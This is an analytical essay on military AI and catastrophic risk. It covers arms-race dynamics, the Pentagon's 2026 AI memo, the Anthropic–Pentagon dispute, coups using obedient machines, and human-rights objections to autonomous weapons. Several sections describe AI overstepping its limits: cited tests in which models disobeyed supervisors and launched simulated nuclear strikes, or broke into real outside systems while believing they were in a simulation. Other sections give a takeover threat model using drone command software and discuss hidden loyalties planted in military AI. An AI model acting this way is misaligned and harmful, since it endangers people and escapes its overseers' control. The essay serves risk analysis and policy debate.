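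Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. They quote a warning from Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who applied the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative seemed to be defeat. In Armstrong's model, this attitude corresponds to an enmity close to 1.

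A race could also lead to war before anyone built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for an American project. If China could steal the results, the United States would gain no lasting lead. If China could not, it might attack data centres or chip factories to prevent a permanent defeat. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over research that looked harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also note that a race could worsen a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

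It is unclear how much of the race to advanced AI comes from military rivalry. Fujimoto and Benz point out that companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. If defence ministries stopped buying AI, the companies would still compete for customers and investors. Military rivalry may have a larger effect on regulation. According to Rendall and his co-authors, opponents of AI rules, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. In Ord's formula, military rivalry contributes only the extra speed and lost caution that would disappear without it, and nobody has measured either.

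### What the Pentagon ordered in January 2026

The clearest evidence that safety margins are under pressure is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed on 9 January 2026. Hegseth describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future" and tells Pentagon leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

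Hegseth does not define alignment. In AI research the word means that a system does what its designers or users intend, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets it this way. The sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates, so Hegseth may partly have meant agreement between offices. The orders that follow are less ambiguous:

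- Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers", and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute.
- The department must be able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and must make this a main criterion when it buys them.
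- New contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so suppliers cannot impose stricter limits of their own.

In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office cut by about half. According to The Decoder, the Navy's AI strategy later repeated the sentence about imperfect alignment. Courtney, a naval officer, calls the January memorandum an "unambiguous mandate" for adopting AI at wartime speed in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for programme managers.

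The 30-day target leaves little time to look for rare failures. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, or 100 a day for a month. For a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, they need about 10,000 a day. Testers may manage that many with software that summarises documents, but not with exercises involving officers, aircraft and a simulated enemy. The results may also not apply to the model that arrives the following month.

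Hegseth proposes instead to test AI by giving it to troops and "gathering feedback within days not years". This is a reasonable way to find common faults, and perhaps some that a laboratory would miss, but a poor way to find a fault that appears only in a nuclear crisis.

Critics sometimes overstate the case. Hegseth orders measures of both deployment speed and each system's effect on missions, but Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI surge is a reckless, unviable defense strategy* complains that the department measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. The board also cannot waive testing that Congress has required. The memorandum gives no figures for how much testing anyone has dropped, so it is better evidence of what the department's leaders want than of what its engineers have done.

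All of this evidence also comes from one country. The models predict that rivals will cut safety together, and testing that would require comparable information about China and Russia.

### Reliability and the pace of adoption

Commanders have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, since an army that fields a faulty drone may lose a battle or kill its own soldiers. Emery-Xu and his co-authors mention the argument that states have rarely used biological weapons partly because these weapons can easily infect the side that uses them. The same self-interest should keep badly unreliable AI out of service, even without an agreement between rivals.

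Self-interest gives much weaker protection against rare failures that would harm both sides than against everyday ones. Soldiers soon discover that a drone misses half its targets, but they may not discover that a warning system misreads an unusual combination of signals until that combination occurs. Pressure to cut testing is therefore likely to weaken protection against the accidents that matter for existential risk more than it weakens everyday reliability.

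Slow adoption also provides some protection, since software that has not reached a command post can't mislead anyone there. Rendall and his co-authors acknowledge, as Paul Scharre and others have argued, that even brilliant inventions must go through procurement and production. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office on a programme to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments and measure progress, which suggests that the programme was not far advanced. Hegseth's decision to set up a board to remove barriers to adoption also suggests that those barriers were slowing it.

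But the Pentagon now adopts some tools very quickly. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, about half of the three million personnel it is meant to serve. Many use it for routine office work, but others use it for military planning and combat operations. Slow procurement of ships and aircraft is therefore little reassurance that AI software will also spread slowly.

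### Is it an arms race?

Scharre, who studies military technology, rejected the term "arms race" for AI in a 2021 article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Scholars usually reserve "arms race" for rivals who build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other, and Scharre argued that military spending on AI was too small to qualify. AI is also a general-purpose technology, and a state cannot count it as it counts warships. Scharre still thought military competition in AI was dangerous, partly because the belief in an arms race could lead states to cut corners on testing.

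Researchers who oppose racing have another reason to avoid the term "race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that countries were not yet racing to build artificial general intelligence. They pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many leading models for anyone to use. Rendall and his co-authors add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

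There is some evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to a plan by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to pursue superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. But this is a company's plan rather than a government's, and it concerns superintelligence, not putting existing AI into weapons. The US government now openly says it is in a race on military AI, and Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race".

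Safety depends on what each government believes about the other, which spending figures can't establish. In the game of trust, a state that wrongly thinks its rival is cutting tests will cut its own, giving the rival a real reason to do the same. Officials may therefore help start a race by exaggerating how intensely states are already competing.

### The danger of holding back alone

Defenders of racing reply that restraint is dangerous if the rival does not share it. In the payoff table, a state that tests fully while its rival cuts testing always gets the worst result. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, partly for the sake of safety. In his view, a country with a comfortable lead can slow down at the critical moment and use part of that lead to make its AI safe, which a country level with its rival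 cannot do.

Armstrong's model partly supports this argument. When both sides' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level rises with the size of its lead. But the model holds the laggard's capability fixed, whereas a real rival might respond to an American effort by speeding up, stealing the technology or attacking. Rendall and his co-authors also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the leader uses its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Hegseth's memorandum supports their doubt, because it claims that the United States is already ahead and then orders it to go faster.

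Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic because each side's behaviour affects the other's. A state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and it can also offer agreements or threaten penalties. This argument is persuasive if the race is a game of trust, but weaker if it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a rival sure of the other side's restraint would still gain by cheating. A government that relies on the argument needs a way to detect cheating and enough time to respond.

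Company leaders face the same problem. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Companies that all want to slow down may keep racing if none trusts the others to stop. The US government could enforce a common limit on American companies, but President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

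The argument against unilateral restraint is stronger for a pause in development than for testing. A state that tests its systems fully can still outspend its rival and field the systems that pass. Testing delays each system by some months, which a country with a large lead can usually tolerate. A country that is losing a war may not be able to wait, and its commanders could reasonably accept a drone that often fails. They would have much less reason to accept untested software in a system that warns of nuclear attack, because fielding it a few months earlier would bring very little benefit.

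## Handing lethal decisions to machines

Armed forces that compete on speed have a reason to let machines decide whom to attack, because waiting for a person's approval slows a weapon down. Researchers who oppose "ceding lethal control" may do so for any of three reasons. One is that making rules for autonomous weapons would be practice for making rules for more capable AI. Another is that armed machines would give an AI system with harmful aims a ready means of using force. The third is that machines may carry out orders soldiers would refuse, which could help someone seize power and keep it. These arguments rest on different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the other two.

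### A rehearsal for governing advanced AI

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre finds several parallels between autonomous weapons and artificial general intelligence besides secrecy and the pressure to race. Governments and armed forces will certainly help develop autonomous weapons and may well help develop general AI. In both fields, it is unclear who is responsible when a system does harm, and people cannot fully predict or control its behavior. The danger also shifts from incompetence to competence as the systems improve. A crude drone might mistake a bus for a troop carrier, while a much better one could find and kill everyone on a list.

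Aguirre also sees a technical parallel between weapons and other AI systems. A weapon can be good at killing enemies long before it can judge whether an attack would be lawful, and that judgment might require AI as general as human intelligence. Other AI systems have a milder form of this problem, since it is often easier to make them capable than to make them behave well. Aguirre hopes that people who confront the problem in weapons will become more cautious about assuming that AI does what its makers want.

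The reasons for starting with weapons are partly political. Bodies that write rules for AI, such as the OECD and the European Union, tend to leave out military uses because this makes agreement easier. Governments therefore get little practice bargaining over AI when their security is at stake, as it would be in a race to build general AI. Autonomous weapons were also unpopular. In a survey that campaigners commissioned, 61% opposed them and 22% supported them. Few arms makers were yet earning money from the kinds a treaty might ban. Aguirre concluded in 2020 that these weapons gave military powers their easiest opportunity to show they could agree.

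The critic who disputed Aguirre's figures on nuclear war expected agreement on a ban to become harder as autonomous weapons became more useful in battle. The war in Ukraine supports this prediction. Ukraine and Russia both use drones with some autonomy, and a government that signed a ban today would give up weapons its army wants.

The critic also doubted that people had learned much from earlier treaties, and was unsure whether the 1997 Ottawa Treaty held any lessons for general AI. That treaty bans anti-personnel landmines, which are a crude kind of autonomous weapon because they explode without anyone deciding to attack. Aguirre answered that the treaty had done good but was the wrong comparison. He said the Biological Weapons Convention was a better one, and that people had learned something from it about governing dangerous technology.

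Aguirre did not spell out the lessons of the Biological Weapons Convention, and they are mixed. The convention, in force since 1975, resembles a possible agreement on AI more closely than the landmine treaty does. It concerns a science with many civilian uses, and its members include the United States, Russia and China, none of which has joined the landmine treaty. The convention may have made biological weapons shameful, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which included the laboratory behind the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

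A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problem, because inspectors have no instrument for checking AI as they do for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz add that research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. Governments that wanted to enforce a treaty would have to work on this problem, and a solution would also help with general AI.

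Inspectors would, however, learn little from a drone treaty about tracking data centres and advanced chips, which is how they might police general AI. Developers train the most capable models in large data centres that are hard to hide, while a drone can choose its target using a small commercial computer, like the one in the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia.

The critic thought that governments could reach agreements more easily in other fields that affect armies, such as civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. Aguirre replied that almost nobody cares about a treaty on internet connectivity, and that if agreement is easy, there may be little to gain from it. The reply is fair, but it also counts against choosing autonomous weapons because agreement on them would be easy. If armies give up nothing under a treaty, their acceptance of it is weak evidence that they would accept one that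 required them to give up a lot. To be a useful precedent, a treaty has to restrict weapons that armies want, which makes it harder to negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI, and that confidence-building measures could be useful in the meantime.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can fail to cooperate even when they know cooperation would benefit them all, and Aguirre agreed. A joint declaration against killer robots would therefore be a weak precedent, because governments would still need a way to check compliance and respond to cheating.

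The critic also thought a ban would be practice for the wrong task, since the aim is to develop general AI safely, not to prohibit it. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wants to ban every autonomous weapon. The treaty Aguirre had in mind would start with cheap anti-personnel drones and leave out missile defences. Governments would negotiate over the cases in between, and could add rules on sales and on tracing attacks to their source. The negotiations would give them practice in separating acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, which they would also need to do for general AI.

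A failed campaign could set a bad precedent by showing governments that they can ignore most AI researchers without consequences. Aguirre acknowledged in 2020 that international talks were struggling to make progress. Suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 10%, as Ord estimates, and that a successful treaty on autonomous weapons would cut it to 9.9%. If the campaign has a one-in-five chance of success, the expected benefit is a 0.02 percentage point reduction in risk. But if failure would raise the risk by 0.025 points, the four-in-five chance of failure would cancel that benefit.

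With these invented numbers, the campaign does more harm than good if a failure does more than a quarter as much harm as a success does good. But a failed negotiation may do no harm, and it can leave definitions, draft rules and experienced diplomats for the next attempt.

### A ready means of force for a misaligned AI

Without weapons, a misaligned AI system (one with aims its makers did not intend) has to act through computers, or through people it deceives or pays. If armed forces had put their weapons under software control, such a system might be able to use force directly. According to Fujimoto and Benz, defence contractors have built command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically, and have formed partnerships with leading AI companies. An AI system that controlled this software could direct all the drones that take orders from it, without having to run inside each one.

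Several other things must be true before this adds to existential risk:

- The AI system has harmful aims and can plan around the people who would try to stop it.
- It can gain control of the weapons, either because an armed force put it in charge or because it can break into the command network.
- The weapons are numerous enough to matter and can keep operating without human help. A drone with a 20-minute battery is soon useless if nobody recharges it.
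- People cannot switch the weapons off or destroy them in time.
- The system could not achieve the same thing as easily without them.

The last condition matters because, in Ord's formula, military AI contributes only the risk that would disappear without it. A system far more capable than people might be able to engineer a virus or build its own weapons, so it would have little need for an army's drones. A much weaker system could not keep control of the drones if it got them. Existing weapons would make the most difference to a system between these extremes, like the one in this invented example.

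| Invented case | Chance that a takeover succeeds without armed machines | With armed machines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 0% | 1% | 1 point |
| System about as capable as a large organisation | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| System far more capable than people | 95% | 97% | 2 points |

Suppose there is a 5% chance this century that a misaligned AI system attempts a takeover that would be permanent if it succeeded. Armed machines add one percentage point to existential risk if the system is about as capable as a large organisation, but only a tenth of a point if it is far more capable than people. Someone who expects AI to pass quickly through the level of a large organisation will therefore worry less about weapons than someone who expects it to stay near that level for years.

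Target-recognition software like that in the Zaporizhzhia drone is too simple to have aims in this sense. The concern is about general-purpose models, and most of the evidence about them comes from tests. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and others, in which some models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes in a simulation. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests after being told they were in a simulation.

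Both findings show that capable models sometimes go beyond what people have authorised, though neither shows that a model was trying to gain power. Mistaking reality for a simulation would be especially dangerous in a weapon, because armed forces test and train such systems in simulations.

### Orders that soldiers refuse

A ruler who wants to turn an army on the public needs people to carry out the order, and sometimes they refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In 1989, however, when the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing, the army replaced him and other officers carried out the order. Still, not knowing in advance how many soldiers will refuse probably deters some plotters.

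Machines that always obeyed would remove a coup plotter's uncertainty about whether soldiers will follow orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes several ways a small group could use such machines to take power. A head of state could give the orders through the normal chain of command. Someone at the company that built the machines could plant a hidden loyalty in their software. Plotters with superior hacking tools could take over some of the machines and disable others. The paper notes that past coups have succeeded with small forces and good timing, so plotters would not need to control most of an army.

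Machines that run the same software also tend to make the same choice. Suppose a plot needs 50 unit commanders to obey, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If the 50 units are instead made up of machines running the same software, and that software has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey is 95%. If the units were split among five independent designs, each with a 5% chance of refusing, the chance would still be 77%.

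The example exaggerates how much protection people provide, since plotters choose commanders they trust and soldiers influence each other. It also shows that using several machine designs is only a modest safeguard if each one nearly always obeys.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from a national coup to a permanent world tyranny. On Ord's definition, a coup in one country could become an existential catastrophe if it led to a terrible regime that controlled all or most of the world and never ended. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the ruling group split, the army changed sides or a foreign enemy won. Obedient machines would prevent the army from changing sides and might make splits in the ruling group easier to suppress. But they would not stop the ruler from dying, and other countries would have machines of their own.

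One participant in the discussion of Aguirre's essay thought a lasting global tyranny might be about as likely as some of the better-known existential catastrophes. The only numerical estimates this person knew of came from the economist Bryan Caplan, who guessed in 2008 that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century, or five times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. Caplan's figure is one person's guess and predates today's AI.

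Machines also depend on people to refuel, rearm and repair them, and to run the factories and communications networks. These workers could refuse to help, but a mechanic is further from the killing than a soldier who fires a gun, and may not know what a drone will do next. A ruler would also need fewer mechanics than soldiers, and could choose them for their loyalty. A coup might be over before the workers could organise a strike, so this dependence is a better safeguard against a lasting tyranny than against a coup. The safeguard would weaken if machines also took over repairs and production.

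### Could machines refuse too?

Engineers could try to build weapons that refuse unlawful orders. A well-designed machine might do this more reliably than a soldier, who may obey out of fear, hatred or loyalty to comrades. Human armies have carried out many massacres, so replacing soldiers with machines would not always make atrocities easier. The outcome would depend on the machines' design, which would normally be chosen by the government whose unlawful orders they are supposed to refuse.

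Aguirre sees a dilemma in this. A weapon that can disobey its user could become one that nobody can control, but a weapon that cannot disobey removes one of the existing barriers to atrocities. Judging whether an order is lawful can also be very hard, especially in a constitutional crisis, when two officials may both claim command. An enemy could exploit the ability to refuse, for example by making a military base look like a hospital.

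One compromise is to let machines refuse orders only by doing nothing. A drone that may decline to fire, but always obeys an order to land or shut down, is of little use to a misaligned AI trying to stay in control. The compromise gives less protection against a coup, because plotters may need only a few obedient units as long as the rest stand aside, and machines that stopped whenever their orders conflicted would stand aside. Doing nothing could also be disastrous in missile defence.

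Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments also divide control of the machines by buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Nuclear forces already apply a similar principle when they require two people to act together to launch a weapon. The people who authorise the machines could then refuse an order, so the software would not have to decide what is lawful. But each extra approval takes time, and a government that feared falling behind a rival would be tempted to remove it.

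### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over who sets the limits on autonomous weapons became public in the United States in early 2026. Anthropic had supplied AI to the US government's classified networks since June 2024. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions conflicted with Hegseth's January order that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept.

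Amodei refused two days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. This is close to the argument about soldiers' refusal, though Amodei did not mention coups. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted.

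Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He called these threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

Hegseth replied on X that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, Breaking Defense reported. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In the order, Judge Rita Lin described the government's record of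 its reasons as "slim".

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier.

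On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important military operations to fail.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The petition was still undecided on 20 November.

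The Pentagon has not waited for the result, and in September it was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). One company's refusal therefore does little to limit what the Pentagon can do if other capable suppliers accept its terms. According to Amodei, the two exceptions had not, to Anthropic's knowledge, held back military use of its models, which suggests that they had little effect even before the dispute.

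Anthropic cited the unpredictability of AI as a reason to keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, while two of the appeal judges saw it as a reason to let the Pentagon distrust Anthropic as a supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as worrying at the hearing that "the model is still unpredictable", while Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". The courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that disagrees with it, and neither had to decide whether machines should be allowed to kill without human approval.

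The Pentagon's supporters object to a private company having a say in military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that an army faces operational uncertainty when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful uses. The concern about coups gives this objection some force. A contract that forbids domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons would make it harder for a president to stage a coup, but a company that could restrict or disable an army's software would have power that no voter gave it. Davidson and his co-authors fear plots by company insiders as well as by heads of state.

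Legislators could set a limit that binds the Pentagon and all its suppliers. The office of Rep. Whitesides (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 27 February, objecting that the ultimatum to Anthropic sidestepped congressional oversight. A contract that allows "any lawful use" protects the public only as far as the law does. Amodei gave the example of surveillance, noting that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of any person's life.

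## The human-rights case against killing by machine

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI is not reliable enough to run them. Human-rights organisations object to many of these weapons even when the weapons work perfectly, because they think letting a machine decide to kill someone wrongs that person. Their objection is based on the harm to each victim rather than the chance of a much larger disaster, which is the starting point for catastrophic-risk researchers.

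Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, set out most of the case in a 2013 report to its Human Rights Council. He asked governments to stop testing, making and using autonomous weapons until they had agreed on international rules. The fullest recent version is Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Human Rights Watch also co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 organisations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants binding rules too.

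### Obeying the law of war

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. It also forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The campaigners' argument runs as follows:

1. To obey these rules, an attacker often has to judge what people intend and how much a target is worth.
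2. Machines cannot make such judgements reliably.
3. Machines that choose their own targets will therefore kill people unlawfully.

Many fighters wear no uniform, so an attacker can identify them only by what they do. A machine would have to tell a fighter in plain clothes from a civilian holding a large piece of metal, an example Heyns gives. It would also have to recognise a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender. Weighing civilian harm is harder still, because the value of a target changes during a battle and the law relies on ideas such as "common sense" and "good faith".

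Heyns thought machines might obey the law in some situations, for example if they only returned fire on a traditional battlefield. Human Rights Watch finds it implausible that they could ever do what the law requires, partly because they lack emotions and cultural knowledge. That prediction may prove wrong, since AI now interprets scenes and behaviour far better than it did in 2013. But a cheap drone's small computer can't run the most capable models. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) warned that opponents can manipulate image-recognition software and that it is "brittle", meaning it can fail unpredictably in real conditions.

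Police face stricter rules on lethal force than soldiers do. They may use it only to protect life and only as a last resort, so they are expected to try persuasion first. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could calm someone down, and says a frightened person might not know how to behave in front of one. The machine might then mistake fear for a threat.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could obey the law of war better than soldiers do, and proposed an "ethical governor", software that would keep a military robot within that law. Heyns acknowledges the case for this view. Robots do not kill out of panic or revenge, and they do not rape. A soldier who meets a stranger may shoot at once to survive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. Supporters say robots should be compared with real soldiers, whose record is often poor. If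 robots did better, armies might have a duty to use them.

Much of this benefit comes from keeping soldiers out of danger, which doesn't require autonomy. A person steering a robot from a distance doesn't need to shoot first either. Autonomy helps only where the enemy jams the link or a human would react too slowly. Arkin describes robots that someone could build, but an army might prefer less cautious ones. Heyns warns that more frequent wars could cancel the benefit, and he puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapons. Arkin's supporters have not met that burden, because no public data compare autonomous weapons with soldiers in similar fighting.

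### Responsibility for mistakes

Human-rights law gives victims a right to a remedy, which includes the prosecution of serious crimes. Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons would defeat this right:

1. Justice for an unlawful killing requires a person whom a court can hold responsible.
2. If a machine kills unlawfully and nobody intended or foresaw it, no person is guilty, and punishing the machine would be pointless.
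3. Some victims of autonomous weapons would therefore have no remedy.

Human Rights Watch thinks the doctrine of command responsibility is a poor way to hold commanders responsible for what autonomous weapons do. The doctrine makes officers answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The group argues that a commander often could not foresee what the weapon would do and could not punish it afterwards. Suing the manufacturer is also difficult. American courts generally do not hold defence contractors liable for harm their products cause, and Heyns points out that many victims would have to sue in a foreign country without the money to do so.

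But a commander is also responsible for choosing a weapon, whether or not it resembles a subordinate. Suppose tests show that a drone wrongly identifies one civilian in 1,000 as a fighter, and a commander sends a swarm of these drones to scan 5,000 civilians. The commander can't know which civilians the drones will attack, but should expect about five mistakes. A court could ask whether accepting those deaths was lawful, much as it could for an airstrike. Command responsibility is a weaker answer when the tests were poor or the conditions were new, because perhaps nobody knew the error rate.

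Ordinary missiles also malfunction and kill people without anyone being guilty of a crime. Autonomous weapons differ mainly in how often this might happen and how hard it would be for investigators to explain. Heyns suggested remedies including naming a responsible person in advance, recording every lethal operation and reviewing all the footage. A machine's records might even make some killings easier to investigate than those by soldiers. The argument therefore supports strict rules on testing and record-keeping more clearly than a complete ban. But Heyns also said that a weapon for which nobody could be responsible should be unlawful.

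### Sorting people by sensor data

A weapon that chooses human targets has to compare what its sensors detect with a target profile, which might include a person's heat, weight, shape or way of walking. Campaigners draw two conclusions from this. One concerns discrimination:

1. The law forbids unequal protection on grounds such as race, sex or disability.
2. Software that recognises people tends to make more mistakes about some groups than others.
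3. A weapon that relied on it would therefore put those groups at greater risk of wrongful attack.

Human Rights Watch cites a 2018 study of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces. The systems were wrong about light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was more than 20% in one system and more than 34% in the other two. The companies soon reduced their errors, and guessing gender is a different task from recognising a fighter. The study shows that large differences in accuracy between groups can go unnoticed in products already on sale, but it doesn't estimate error rates for weapons.

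Autonomous weapons could also endanger people whose bodies or behaviour the software does not account for. A machine might mistake a metal cane for a gun, or give a spoken warning that a deaf person cannot hear. Human Rights Watch describes a test of an AI model that would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that the wheelchair would move forwards. More data made the model more confident in its mistake. Young men could also be at greater risk, since most fighters in military records are men.

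Soldiers have prejudices too, and engineers can measure a machine's errors and sometimes correct them. Human Rights Watch answers that people can learn to check their biases and that courts can hold them to account. It also acknowledges that collecting more data about minorities might reduce errors but would require more surveillance of them. The discrimination argument is strongest where an army has not tested its software on the people who live where it will be used.

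The other conclusion is that target profiles dehumanise people, even if they contain no errors:

1. Respect for a person requires treating them as an individual.
2. A weapon that selects people by profile treats them as interchangeable collections of data.
3. Using such a weapon against people is therefore disrespectful, whomever it selects.

Stop Killer Robots calls this "digital dehumanisation". Armies have long used crude profiles too, such as a uniform, which makes its wearer a target regardless of character. Campaigners would answer that a soldier who sees the uniform can also notice that the person wearing it is injured, very young or surrendering.

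### Israel's targeting tools in Gaza

The best-known case of AI-assisted targeting is Israel's use of software in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says the organisation has documented the Israeli military's use of automated digital tools. People approve the strikes, so these are decision-support systems, but they raise many of the same problems as autonomous weapons.

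The most disputed tool is Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said staff knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, but often spent only about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

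The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people it could lawfully attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the army used software to bring together information about suspected militants. In a public talk in 2023, an Israeli intelligence officer had said that the army used machine learning to find suspected members of an armed group from examples of known ones. The dispute is over how much officers relied on such results, how often the results were wrong and how carefully anyone checked them.

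Pousadela (2025) writes in *Killer Robots* that algorithms in Gaza generated "kill lists" of up to 37,000 targets. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the figure counts people marked as suspects, and nobody outside the army knows how many of them it approved for attack. If the officers' account is right, the list would have included about 3,700 people by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have approved all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Records of how long officers spent on each target could help check their account, but the army controls those records.

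Human Rights Watch warns about tools that locate targets by their mobile phones. Signals from phone masts don't give a precise position, and they can't show who is carrying the phone. An officer who checked only that a target was male would not notice that the location was wrong or that another man had the phone.

### A machine's decision to kill

Dignity is the hardest of these arguments to test against evidence. Its premises are moral:

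1. Every person has inherent worth, so whoever decides to kill someone must understand what that life is worth.
2. A machine cannot understand this.
3. Letting a machine decide to kill a person therefore violates that person's dignity.

The argument applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Heyns wrote that "machines lack morality and mortality" and should not have the power of life and death over people. In his view, a human being has to decide on lethal force and take moral responsibility for each death. He also reported the fear that such weapons are a kind of mechanical pesticide that treats people like vermin. He considered the moral objection overriding because, if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide whom to kill, their technical competence cannot justify using them.

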